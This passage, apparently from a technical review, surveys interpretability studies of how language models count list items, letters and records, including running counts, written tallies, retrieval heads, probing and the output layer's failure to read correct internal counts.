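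The mechanism is even less useful for counting letters. It uses each token's total length, which doesn't indicate how many of its letters are r's. It also relies on an average token length, and there is no similar shortcut for counting the r's in a single word.

Other evidence suggests that explicit tasks can use the same kind of mechanism. The @@ illusion affected Haiku's answers about which text was shorter, and Llama's three heads respond to targets stated in the prompt as well as to inferred ones. But these tasks require the model to compare lengths or stop at a target, not to report a total. *LARFT* (2026), a paper on training models to follow length instructions, also separates tracking length from planning it. In Qwen2.5 7B, probes could detect the length of a finished response in early layers, while information about the planned length appeared only in deeper ones.

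A direct test would be to ask Haiku for the number of characters in a line and replace its internal count, as the researchers did for line breaks. If the reported number changed to match the replacement, the model would be using the same count for both tasks. If the line breaks changed but the reported number did not, it would have a separate way of answering.

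## Running counts in lists, with and without written reasoning

Dai and Fan's transplants showed that some open models carry a running count from one list item to the next. In *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025) examined that count one item at a time. Their text experiments used Qwen2.5 7B and a Llama 3 model of similar size, with lists of one to nine items. Some lists repeated one item, as in "apple, apple, apple", and others mixed several.

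### Reading the count at a single item

Hasani and colleagues first tried the logit lens, but found it too noisy for numbers. They then built a tool called CountScope, which has the model itself decode the count:

1. Run the model on a list and save the vectors at one token, such as the fourth apple.
2. Give the model a minimal prompt that contains a placeholder item and asks how many items there are.
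3. Replace the placeholder's vectors with the saved ones and see which number the model gives.

If the model answers "four", the number must come from the transplanted vectors, because the minimal prompt does not contain four items. The table shows the average probability of the correct running count in Qwen2.5 7B. For commas, the correct count is the number of the item after the comma.

| Item number | Item, identical list | Item, mixed list | Comma before it, identical list | Comma before it, mixed list |
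|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 7 | 0.94 | 0.07 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

In lists of identical items, both the items and the commas carry the running count. In mixed lists, the commas still indicate the count reliably, but the items indicate it poorly from the sixth one on, though Hasani and colleagues describe the pattern in these lists as slightly weaker.

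### Carrying the count into another list

In a transplant similar to Dai and Fan's, the researchers replaced the first items of one list with the last items of another. Suppose the last two apples of a seven-item list replace the first two of a five-item list. A model that continues from 7 will count the three remaining apples as 8, 9 and 10 and answer 10, while a model that recounts the text will answer 5.

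The supplement to *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models* reports that when the question came before the list and two items were moved, the average probability of the continued count was 0.82 in Qwen2.5 and 0.70 in Llama 3. The probability was close to zero when only one item was moved, perhaps because a single item brings no comma with it. When two items were moved without the comma between them, the probability was 0.58 in Qwen2.5 and 0.17 in Llama 3.

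Moving two items also had little effect when the question came after the list. The probability of the continued count was then 0.10 in Qwen2.5 and zero in Llama 3. The evidence that the models continue a running count is therefore strong only when the question comes before the list.

Hasani and colleagues conclude that the model bases its answer on the largest running count anywhere in the list. If the last apple of an eight-item list receives the vectors of the last apple of a five-item list, the answer tends to be 7 rather than 5. If the last apple of the five-item list receives the vectors from the eight-item list, the answer tends to be 8.

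This method can fail when the count restarts partway through a list. In a list of two apples, three oranges and four more apples, the running count for apples ended at 4 instead of 6. The count restarted after a long interruption but continued after a single orange.

The researchers also subtracted the average vector for the third position from the average for the sixth, and added the difference to the vector for the third item of a list. This shifted the model's answer towards a total three higher. Differences calculated from lists of fruit also worked on lists of animals, with an average accuracy of 68%.

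### Whether larger counts need more layers

Researchers can also use CountScope to find the layer at which a count becomes readable, by transplanting an item's vectors only up to a certain layer. In nine-item lists, the smallest counts became readable at about layer 5 of Qwen2.5's 28, and the largest at about layer 16. Hasani and colleagues infer that larger counts need more layers and that models fail on long lists because they run out of layers.

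However, the model cannot be using a fixed number of layers per item. At about 1.4 layers per item, Qwen2.5 would run out of layers at around 18 items, but it still counted 13% of lists of 21 to 30 items correctly. The Llama 3 model, which has 32 layers, counted 49% correctly. Depth may limit precision without setting a maximum count. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) also disputes the explanation, arguing that poor tracking of the count does not cause these failures.

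### Commas that mislead the count

Because the commas' vectors hold the running count, changing them should change the model's answer. Hasani and colleagues replaced the vector of every comma in a list with that of the first comma. On a scale from 0 to 1, performance fell by an average of 0.75 for lists of identical items and 0.97 for lists of mixed items.

They also changed the commas in the text. The table shows accuracy on identical lists with the question at the end.

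| Commas in the list | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92% | 94% |
| All removed | 97% | 19% |
| Some removed | 56% | 8% |
| Some repeated | 8% | 56% |
| Some replaced with other separators | 8% | 17% |

Qwen2.5 counts list items just as well without commas, but irregular commas cause errors. It seems to use commas as a shortcut when they are present. Llama 3 depends on them more. The lists had at most nine items, which is within the models' capacity, so their length does not explain the errors.

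### Splitting a long list

A count that restarts can help if the model writes down each partial count before adding them. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) used vertical bars to split long lists of identical items into parts. They asked the model to write the count for each part and then the total. Each part had 6 to 9 items for open models and 15 to 25 for the two closed ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

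To separate the effect of the bars from that of the writing, they tested every combination:

| Model and list length | Unsplit, direct answer | Unsplit, written steps | Split, direct answer | Split, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 11–20 items | 38% | 45% | 20% | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B, 11–20 items | 80% | 29% | 8% | 84% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 31–40 items | 40% | 30% | 0% | 55% |
| GPT-4o, 91–100 items | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
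| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 91–100 items | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

For the first four models, written steps on unsplit lists either made little difference to accuracy or lowered it. Splitting the lists with bars, without written steps, also lowered accuracy. Only using bars and written steps together improved it, though for Llama 3 on these shorter lists the result was barely better than answering directly.

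The drop in accuracy from bars alone is consistent with the earlier finding that models output the largest running count. If the count restarts at every bar, the largest running count is the size of the largest part. On lists of 11 to 30 items, 43.6% of Llama 3's wrong answers were that number, compared with 13% of Qwen2.5's. A version of Qwen2.5 trained for mathematics did well on split lists without written steps, so some models can add the partial counts internally.

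### How partial counts become a total

Take a list of 19 apples split into parts of 7, 4 and 8. In Qwen2.5 7B, the evidence suggests that the count proceeds as follows:

1. The running count reaches 7 in the first part, restarts and reaches 4 in the second, then restarts and reaches 8 in the third. CountScope finds each total at the end of its part, most reliably at the last comma.
2. When the model writes the count for the second part, attention heads in layers 19 to 23 read mainly from the last apple and last comma of that part. The most important is head 13 in layer 22.
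3. When the model writes the total, it attends to the written counts and hardly at all to the apples. Head 1 in layer 22 is now the most important, and the sum is 7 + 4 + 8 = 19.

Several interventions support this account. Zeroing the vectors of the last comma and apple in a part made that part's correct count much less likely. Blocking individual heads identified heads 13 and 1.

The researchers also swapped the vectors around the second written count between two responses, in layers 18 to 24, without changing the text. Suppose the second response has parts of 5, 6 and 3, for a total of 14. After the swap, the model gave a total of 21 (7 + 6 + 8) in the first response and 12 (5 + 4 + 3) in the second. The total therefore depends on the vectors at the written counts, even when they don't match the visible digits.

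Most remaining errors came from the partial counts. Splitting a list keeps these counts small, but Llama 3 still got 48% of them right. It was 96% accurate at adding the counts it had written.

### Records hidden in long text

Written reasoning helps much more when the items differ. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues inserted 1 to 20 records into distractor passages from essays and asked the model to count the records. A typical record reads "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86." Each record in a passage named a different city.

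The researchers made twelve comparisons between a model that reasoned first and one that answered directly. Ten used the same model with reasoning switched on or off, and the other two used separate models from the same family. The passages were 1,000 to 20,000 tokens long.

Reasoning raised average accuracy in every comparison, by 28 to 63 percentage points. The smallest gain was for Ministral 3 8B, from 50.1% to 78.1%, and the largest was for Qwen3 14B, from 35.5% to 98.6%. Even in short passages of 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of direct answers fell from 100% for 3 records to 30% for 10 and zero for 20.

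Reasoning became less reliable in longer passages. Shan and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which each record has the same chance γ of causing an error. The chance of counting N records correctly is then

(1 − γ)ᴺ

If γ is 2%, the model will count 20 records correctly 67% of the time. If a longer passage raises γ to 5%, that falls to 36%. The formula fits the median results well, but that does not prove that the errors are independent or that they all come from missed records.

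In one extreme case, reasoning made the answers less accurate. With a single record in 100,000 tokens, Qwen3 32B answered correctly in 22 of 30 trials without reasoning but only 14 of 30 with it. In 12 of the 30 trials with reasoning, the model reached the 4,096-token reasoning limit, often while repeating itself.

### Broad and targeted retrieval

Shan and colleagues then examined Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 E4B on passages of about 10,000 tokens. When these models answer directly, certain attention heads spread their attention over many records at once, which the researchers call broad retrieval. They score each head by

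B = M × eᴴ / N

where M is the share of the head's attention that goes to the records, N is the number of records, and H is the entropy of the way the head divides its attention among them. The term eᴴ is the effective number of records it attends to. A head that gives 60% of its attention to records, evenly divided over five out of ten, has an eᴴ of 5 and a score of 0.6 × 5/10 = 0.3.

When the models reason, they list the records one after another. Just before each new entry, some heads attend mainly to the next record in the passage. The researchers call this targeted retrieval and score it by the share of attention that goes to that record. In one example, 92%, 89% and 90% of the attention that a Qwen head gave to records went to the correct one as the model prepared to write its third, fourth and fifth entries. This attention helps the model avoid skipping or repeating records.

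The internal representations of the running count also differ between the two methods. Shan and colleagues averaged the vectors for each count from 1 to 10, then assigned each new vector to the count with the nearest average. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Model and reasoning texts used | At records in the passage, direct answer | At entries in the written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
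| Qwen3 8B, selected texts | 46% | 98% |
| Qwen3 8B, unselected texts | 46% | 58.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, unselected texts | 40% | 71.8% |

The often-quoted contrast between 46% and 98% exaggerates the general difference. That comparison used passages with ten records and included only correct, complete reasoning texts that numbered each entry in a consistent format. The written numbers themselves could make the counts easier to separate. With unselected texts, reasoning still made the counts more separable, by 13 points for Qwen and 32 for Gemma.

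The direct-answer vectors contain some information about the count despite their low separability. A linear probe on the passage records predicted the running count with an R² of 0.91 for Qwen and 0.83 for Gemma. The vectors tend to move in the right direction as the count rises, but neighbouring counts overlap. Pushing the vectors along a direction fitted to the running count did not reliably control the answer.

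### Removing heads and moving vectors

To test whether the retrieval heads matter, Shan and colleagues removed them and compared the effect with that of removing random heads in the same layers. When the models answered directly, removing 32 broad-retrieval heads from Qwen changed its count by an average of 54.5% of the true number, and removing six from Gemma changed its count by 24.7%. Removing random heads changed the counts by 4% and 6%, respectively.

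When the models reasoned in writing, removing 128 targeted-retrieval heads from Qwen and six from Gemma increased failures to write the correct next record by 60 and 80 percentage points, respectively, compared with 10 and 7 points for random heads. With the targeted heads removed, the final count was wrong in every trial. That result is less specific to these heads, because removing random heads also increased final-count failures by 37 and 57 points. The heads stayed off for the rest of the response, so removing them could have affected later steps as well as retrieval.

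Another experiment tested how the model keeps its place in the list. In reasoning texts without numbers, the researchers replaced the vectors of one entry with those of the next. For example, a model that has just written the third record receives the vectors from the fourth. If these vectors determine its place, it should skip the fourth record and write the fifth.

Qwen made the predicted jump in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. Writing an entry's own vectors back produced the same jump in 0 trials for Qwen and 2 for Gemma. After a successful jump, the models nearly always continued with the correct next record without another intervention.

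Shan and colleagues take this as evidence of an internal counter that guides retrieval. But the transplanted vectors also contain information about the record itself, such as its city. The model could have found that city in the passage and moved on to the next record without keeping a count. The experiment shows that the vectors mark a place in the list, but not whether they do so with a number.

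The final answer comes from the list the model has written. When the researchers set the vectors of the original records to zero but kept the finished reasoning, accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. When they kept the records and erased the reasoning, accuracy fell to 1% and 15%.

Models can make these gains without a special reasoning mode. The researchers turned that mode off and told the models to list each record as an unnumbered bullet, then give the total. Qwen produced a perfect list and total for 297 of 300 passages, and Gemma for 229.

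### The same two patterns in small transformers

In large models, the difference between the modes could come from their special training. Shan and colleagues therefore trained two small transformers from scratch, each with four layers and eight heads per layer, to count three target characters in shuffled 256-character pieces of Shakespeare. One model learned to write out each target character it found before giving the total, and the other gave the total immediately.

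Given the same design and amount of training, the model that listed the characters reached 95% accuracy, while the model that answered directly reached 21%. The listing model developed targeted-retrieval heads in its last layer, and the direct model developed broad-retrieval heads in its first. Written lists in the training data can therefore be enough to produce targeted retrieval. The researchers trained only one model of each kind, so the exact accuracies could depend on chance.

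### Attention to written counts

A model that reasons could also answer better because it attends more evenly to the original items when it answers. Xue, Wilson and Xiong (2026) tested this in *Counting on Thinking*. They showed seven models 20 to 60 letters, one per conversation turn, then asked which of two letters had occurred more often.

They estimated how much each letter influenced the answer by fitting

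y = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Tx_T

Here y is the model's final preference between the two letters. The value of xᵢ is 1 if the letter at position i is the first target, −1 if it is the second, and 0 if it is neither. A model that counts correctly should give every position the same weight w, since an early letter adds as much to the total as a late one.

Without written reasoning, the last letters had far more influence on the answer than those in the middle, and performance was close to guessing. With reasoning, the letters had nearly equal influence. But attention from the final answer to the original letters hardly changed and was still concentrated on the first and last ones.

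Written reasoning may help because models can use the counts they have written down. In several trials that Xue and colleagues examined closely, the models went back over the letters, wrote down intermediate counts and then directed part of their final attention to those counts. These examples show only where the models attended. Hasani and colleagues' swaps, and the damage caused by erasing the reasoning texts in Shan and colleagues' study, are stronger evidence that written counts determine the answer.

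The models used more reasoning tokens when there were more letters, as expected if they recounted the letters. When the models were given feedback over ten games, their answers without reasoning got worse, although the models became more confident.

### When a written tally helps

These large gains seem to conflict with the zero median change that Dai and Fan found for identical items. If their explanation is right, a written tally helps only when the model can find its place again. A model that has just written "Seoul" can find Seoul in the passage and look for the next record, but in a row of apples, "apple" matches every item.

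The split lists offer the closest comparison because the models and items are the same. For 11 to 20 items, written steps raised Qwen2.5's accuracy from 38% to 45% without bars dividing the list and from 20% to 95% with them. They lowered Llama 3's accuracy from 80% to 29% without bars and raised it from 8% to 84% with them. Written steps helped both models when each count belonged to a marked part of the list.

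The bars also reduce the size of each count, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of being able to find a place. It does show that reasoning does not always help when direct answers are poor, since Qwen2.5 was wrong on most unsplit lists and written steps hardly helped.

A test without an input list also supports the explanation. In *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025) asked five models either to count the items in a list or to write a list of a given length, from 10 to 100 items. When told to number each item, the models were considerably more accurate at writing lists than at counting them. The difference was smaller when they did not count explicitly. A model that numbers the items in its own list does not have to find its place in the prompt.

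Hou, Zorzi and Testolin also compared lists of identical items with mixed lists. The identical lists were only slightly harder to count, a smaller difference than the explanation would suggest. But mixed lists may also contain repeated letters or words, so finding a particular item again is not always easy in them either.

In Xue and colleagues' task, reasoning helped with letters that occurred many times, but the sequences mixed different letters, as GPT-4o mini's strings did, so the result is not a clear counterexample for rows of identical items. The task also didn't require an exact count. In a typical sequence of 40 letters, one target occurred 22 times and the other 18, so a model could miss one or two letters and still choose correctly.

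Gemini 2.5 Pro is a more serious exception. On unsplit lists of 51 to 60 identical items, written steps raised its accuracy from 52% to 95%. It may have divided the list into groups to keep its place as it reasoned, but we can't tell from the accuracy scores. The benefit shrank for longer lists, and accuracy with written steps fell to 60% for lists of 81 to 100 items. Some models in Dai and Fan's comparison also gained from reasoning, so a written tally can help some models count identical items.

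The explanation is harder to reconcile with Claude Sonnet 5's ability to copy far more identical items than it can count. If it can keep its place well enough to copy the list, it should be able to number the items as it copies them. Copying may rely on the copy and the original staying aligned token by token, and inserting numbers may break this alignment. Researchers could test this by having the model copy the list with a meaningless marker after each item. If the markers shorten the longest list it can copy to about the length it can count, the lost alignment would explain the difference.

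## Correct counts inside models that answer wrongly

A model that gives a wrong count may never have worked out the right one, or it may have worked it out but failed to output it. Several 2026 studies of open models argue that the second failure is common. In each, a linear probe finds the right count in the model's vectors even though the model answers wrongly. Developers could fix the second failure with a small correction near the output, but this would not help a model that never worked out the count.

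The studies disagree about where the count gets lost. Some attribute the error to late layers that make a wrong number more likely. Others attribute it to the output layer, which in their view cannot decode the count in the form the model stores it.

### Letter counts in the last layers

In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues tested twelve Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on 10,000 prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%. The base models scored close to that, and the instruction-tuned ones about 40%. Among the base models, Gemma and Qwen mostly answered 1, while Llama gave each of the three answers almost equally often.

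The researchers then trained a linear probe for each letter at each layer. In Qwen2.5 3B, the probes were over 90% accurate at individual tokens in the early layers and over 80% accurate at the last token of the word. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, their accuracy stayed below 80% in every layer.

To find out what happens to the count, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that the model got wrong. At each layer they measured

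gap = P(the model's final answer) − P(the correct answer)

The gap widened most at the end of the network. In Qwen2.5 3B, the attention heads in the last layer added about 9 percentage points, the MLP block in that layer added 8, and the MLP block in the layer before it added 4. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the late widening came from the last MLP block, which added about 7.5 points. The researchers call these components "negative circuits" that suppress the correct answer.

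The gap had to open at some layer, because it starts near zero in early layers, where the lens usually gives little probability to any number, and the researchers chose prompts on which the wrong answer came out ahead. A late layer could widen the gap by suppressing a right answer, or by supplying a default guess when no usable answer has arrived. Removing the suspected blocks and checking whether the right answer appears would help to separate these explanations, but Datta and colleagues did not do this. Their activation patching did identify a late attention head in Qwen2.5 3B that worked against the correct answer, but they patched only prompts on which the model already favoured that answer, so the result is little evidence about the failures.

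Researchers often check a probe with a control task, training it on random labels to see how much it can memorise. Datta and colleagues argue that they did not need one because no word or token in the test set appeared in training. That rules out memorised words, but the probes could still have used clues that carry over to new words, such as word length. Longer words tend to contain more copies of a letter, and the researchers balanced the words by count but not by length.

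They also included a count only if they could find 1,000 words with that many copies of the letter, plus 1,000 words without the letter. Few English words have two j's, so the probe for j probably only had to tell one copy from none. The average accuracy therefore partly measures whether a probe can detect a letter, which Sato and Sasano had already shown is possible from embeddings alone.

### A late block that writes the same wrong number

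Venkatesh asked five small instruction-tuned models to count the items in a list of ten copies of "apple", separated by spaces and each a single token. Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B answered correctly. With commas between the words, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 1.5B also answered correctly, but Llama 3.2 1B still answered 8.

In Llama 3.2 1B, a linear probe at the last token predicted the number of words with an R² above 0.99 from the first layer on. Venkatesh used the logit lens to trace the wrong answer to the MLP block in layer 14, which shifted the favoured answer from 12 to 8. The same shift happened for lists of 8, 9, 10, 12 and 15 words, so the block was not responding to the true count. In all three failing models, the block that finally set the wrong answer lay 85% to 93% of the way through the network. Venkatesh concludes that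 this block overwrites a correct count.

The lens results support only part of this conclusion. In Llama 3.2 1B, the block replaced 12, which was also wrong. In Llama 3.2 3B, the correct answer, 10, ranked first until a block in layer 26 changed it to 14. But 10 also ranked first for lists of 11 and 12 words, so the layers before the block had not turned the count into an exact answer.

Venkatesh then set each block's output to zero. For Llama 3.2 3B, Venkatesh also replaced the output with its average on lists of different words. The table shows the models' answers.

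| Words in the list | 1B, intact | 1B, block zeroed | 3B, block zeroed | 3B, block averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 10 | 8 | 8 | 14 | 11 |
| 11 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| 15 | 8 | 16 | 14 | 14 |

The block in Llama 3.2 1B affects the answer, but removing it never corrects an error. The last column is better evidence for a hidden count. When the block's output was averaged, Llama 3.2 3B answered correctly for lists of 8, 9 and 11 words and was one too high for 10 and 12. The intact model had answered 14 for lists of 10 to 12 words. The model therefore seems to have a usable but approximate count even when it answers wrongly.

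The error depends on the format of the list. Separating the items with line breaks or vertical bars corrected Llama 3.2 3B's answer, as commas did, and the block in layer 26 then favoured 10 over 14. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8 for every repeated word or letter that Venkatesh tried, but counted ten 1s and ten 0s correctly. Venkatesh suggests that the model has learned to associate lists of repeated words with a particular number. Most of these internal results come from one prompt per condition.

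Qwen2.5 3B and 7B made a different mistake when a banana replaced the fifth apple. They did not give the correct count of 9, even though Qwen2.5 3B gave the banana two to four times as much attention as a typical apple in some layers. Venkatesh regards this as another case of information that fails to reach the output. Attention weights alone cannot establish that, because a model can attend to a word without encoding that the word should be left out of the count.

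### Different errors on identical lists

A shared obstacle, such as the way tokenizers split text, should make different models fail in similar ways. Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues tested this in *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* by giving seven models the same 1,300 lists. The lists had 3 to 15 items and were of five kinds: common words, rare words, words in one foreign language, words in several languages, and random strings.

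The models made different kinds of errors. On lists of common words, Qwen2.5 32B was right every time for 10 items but only 5% of the time for 11, which it tended to count as 12. When Llama 3.1 70B was wrong on these lists, its answer was almost always too low. Models from the same family did not always share an error pattern. For example, Gemma 2 27B tended to give even numbers, but Gemma 2 9B did not.

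Tokenization explained little here, because the models counted random strings better than common words even though random strings split into more tokens. When one item in a list was a two-word phrase such as "new york", Qwen2.5 32B usually still gave the number of items if that number was even, and it seldom gave the number of words.

The researchers also trained probes on the last layer's vector at the position where the answer begins, using 520 lists of common words. The last two columns of the table cover only the lists that the model counted wrongly, and show how often one probe found the true count and how often another found the model's wrong answer.

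| Model | Typical error | Model's accuracy | Probe for the true count | Probe for the model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | Nearby even number | 58% | 89% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Nearby even number | 70% | 85% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Nearby even number, less often | 89% | 86% | 44% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | Nearby even number | 40% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 27B | Nearby even number | 39% | 90% | 67% |
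| OLMo 2 32B | A few mid-sized numbers | 30% | 95% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Too low | 47% | 96% | 76% |

Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 7%, so the high scores are not due to chance. The comparison in the last column is less informative for Qwen, which writes 11 and 12 one digit at a time. The probe reads the position just before Qwen writes the 1, when the model may not yet have determined the second digit.

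Ait Hou and colleagues then looked for a correction that would work across models. They reversed the sign of the output of one late MLP block and halved its size. They chose the best layer using half of the errors on odd-length lists, then tested the change on the other half. It corrected 25% of these errors in Qwen2.5 14B and 20% in Qwen2.5 32B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. Earlier trials had suggested about 70% for both families, but they used only eight errors per model.

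Even in Qwen the change was a poor fix. On Qwen2.5 32B it corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. Another intervention pushed the vector away from the average for the wrong answer and towards the average for the true count, which requires knowing the true count in advance. It corrected 28% to 43% of the errors in the three models, but a similar push on lists that Gemma had counted correctly reduced its accuracy from 100% to 35%.

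Writing out the items first worked much better, raising accuracy to at least 97% in Qwen2.5 32B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 2 32B. The researchers conclude that the models can count such lists but have biases towards particular answers. In Qwen2.5 32B, the gap between even and odd lengths was 47 percentage points before instruction tuning and 77 afterwards. The researchers could not identify what in the training data causes this gap.

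### Counts that the output layer may not read

Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, places the problem in the output layer. The score of token k is the product of its row of weights wₖ in this layer and the final vector h:

score(k) = wₖ · h

Suppose the count increases along a direction c perpendicular to wₖ. Moving h along c then does not change the score of token k, so a higher count cannot make that number more likely.

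Garcia mainly studied Qwen3 8B, giving it passages that mention cats among similar animals and asking for the number of cats. Probes trained on average vectors over the cat mentions reached an R² of 0.997. Garcia compared the probes' directions with the rows for number tokens and found them nearly perpendicular. The absolute value of the cosine averaged 0.016 and never exceeded 0.032 at any layer.

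To test whether the output rows caused the wrong answers, Garcia retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9, which contain 36,864 of the model's 8 billion parameters. In the test shown below, the model's answer could only be one of these nine digits. The last column shows the probe's prediction rounded to a whole number.

| Task | Unmodified model | Nine rows retrained | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
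| Items in a passage | 13.7% | 60.7% | 98.7% |
| Letters | 49.3% | 98.0% | 96.8% |
| Addition | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| List length | 57.7% | 99.2% | 100% |

When allowed to write freely, the model with retrained rows scored 0% on items in a passage, compared with 7.2% for the unmodified model. A closer look at these failures found no digits in the first eight tokens of any answer. Garcia therefore describes the nine rows as a diagnostic test, not a repair.

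Another change did work in free generation. Garcia used LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices, on the attention heads' query and value projections, training 7.67 million parameters. Across five runs that mixed items, letters and addition, accuracy averaged 83.1% and ranged from 71.5% to 89.0%. In runs trained only on items in a passage, it was 94.5% to 97.0%. Garcia argues that the attention heads now deliver a stronger count to the output at every step of the answer, whereas new digit rows cannot help if the model starts by writing something else.

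*The Unembedding Bottleneck* (Sunnam, Magazine and colleagues, listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning) reaches a similar conclusion for single-digit counts. It reports that probes can read the count up to the last layer, but that the count's representation is orthogonal to the output weights for digits. A LoRA correction of those weights, guided by the probes, changed about 0.001% of the parameters and raised accuracy by up to 80% across six models.

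Retraining output rows amounts to training a linear probe on the final vector and installing it as the output layer. If the model then answers correctly, the vector contains the count at the position where the model produces its answer. This does little to show why the model originally answered wrongly. The original rows may have been poorly aligned with the direction that encodes the count, the count may have been too weak compared with other signals, or the model may have been preparing to write something other than a number.

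Some of the failure clearly came from the form of the answer. The unmodified Qwen3 8B correctly answered 88.7% of a set of more natural counting questions when Garcia used its chat format and let it write up to 15 tokens. On the original passages, some other token always outscored the digits. Tripling the length of the digit rows without changing their direction raised accuracy from 0% to 26.5%, about the same as when only digits counted as answers.

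### Count or length

In a list of repeated one-token words, a probe that seems to find the count may be detecting the length of the prompt. This affects the results from Venkatesh, whose main probes used 13 prompts, one for each length from 3 to 15 words. A probe could use any quantity that changes smoothly with prompt length to predict the one length left out of its training.

The probes of Ait Hou and colleagues have the same problem, since most common words are single tokens. Their controls do not remove it. Shuffling the labels breaks their link with length as well as with the count. When the model miscounts a list, the list's length still matches the true count and not the model's answer, so a probe that detects length would also beat one trained on the wrong answers.

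A model that encodes the length of such a list has the information it needs to work out the count. This does not mean that it has worked out the count, or that a later component has overwritten the result. A list of nine apples and one banana can distinguish length from count, because it has ten items but a probe for the number of apples should give 9. Venkatesh gave the models this list but trained the probes only on lists in which length and count agree.

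Other studies did separate count from length. Garcia varied the count, the number of other animals and the length of the passage independently, so length alone cannot explain those probe scores. Dai and Fan used mixed lists, in which the number of target items does not depend on the total length. In six open models, they could still read the count along directions nearly perpendicular to those for length, although the models' answers did not reflect it. The lists of repeated words are therefore not needed to support the idea that a model can contain a count it does not report.

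Venkatesh's scores also show that a probe's success is only loosely related to the model's. In the final layer, the probe's R² was 0.86 for Qwen2.5 3B and 0.84 for Qwen2.5 7B, which both answered correctly, but 0.93 for Llama 3.2 3B, which answered incorrectly. For lists of 3 to 15 words, an R² of 0.93 corresponds to a typical error of about one word. If the errors followed a bell curve, rounding the probe's prediction would give the exact count less than 40% of the time.

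An imprecise count can also produce wrong answers even when no late block interferes. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra could recover the count from two models with about 30 billion parameters even when the models answered wrongly. But the average vectors for neighbouring high counts were three to six times closer together than those for low counts. A probe trained specifically to separate such vectors may be able to tell them apart even when the output layer, which also has to predict every other token, cannot.

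### Where the probe reads

A probe can read any vector in the network, but the output layer reads only the final one. *RepProbe* (2026), a benchmark for counting repeated actions in videos, argues for placing the probe on that final vector. The output layer is a linear map of the final vector after normalization, so with different weights it could do anything that a linear probe on the same vector can. This argument applies to the last-layer probes of Ait Hou and colleagues, but not to those that Datta and colleagues placed at the end of a word, several tokens before the answer.

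It does not cover Garcia's averages over the cat mentions either. Averaging can create information about the count. If the vector for the first cat differs from the others, its share of an average over k cats is 1/k, so one can recover k from the average even if no single vector contains it. Garcia acknowledges that no position in the model holds such an average, and also reports an R² of at least 0.99 at the last token of the prompt from layer 2 on.

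A very accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the vectors at the object positions, but changing those vectors had no effect on the answer. In middle layers, changing the vectors at the object positions did affect the answer, although probes could barely read the count there. Dai and Fan found something similar in language models, where editing the readable count at the final token did not change the answer.

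A failed edit is also ambiguous, because the probe may have found the wrong direction. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) examines this problem in Llama 2 7B using people's birth years, for which earlier researchers had found a direction that controls the answer. It reports that probes trained without regularization, a penalty on large weights, tend to find directions that predict the year but do not change the answer when researchers edit them. Venkatesh, Garcia, and Ait Hou and colleagues all used ridge regression, which includes such a penalty, but the penalty does not guarantee that a probe finds a direction the model uses.

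*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) reports a successful edit, in which pushing a small vision-language model's vectors along a probe's direction improved its counting on four sets of synthetic images. The experiment used random directions as a control. Pushing beyond a certain strength made the answers worse. To get comparable evidence for the language models in this section, researchers would have to move the count along the probe's direction and see the answer change by the expected amount.

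### Almost everything is nearly orthogonal

The near-zero cosines that Garcia found between the count direction and the digit rows are about what two random directions would give. In d dimensions, the expected size of the cosine between two random directions is about √(2/(πd)). For the 4,096 dimensions of Qwen3 8B, this is 0.012, close to the measured average of 0.016.

In early layers, this need not be a fault, because a model that counts perfectly could have the same cosines there. After layer 2, the vector passes through more than 30 layers that can change it before it reaches the output layer.

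Garcia anticipates part of this objection with several controls. The direction for the token the model was about to predict had a cosine of 0.115 with the output rows, while the count direction had 0.035. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the cosines between the probe directions and the rows for A, B, C and D were 0.31 to 0.48. Four kinds of probe all gave average cosines of 0.04 or less for counts in the last five layers. High dimensionality therefore does not prevent alignment, and the count direction is less aligned with the output rows than features the model expresses in its output.

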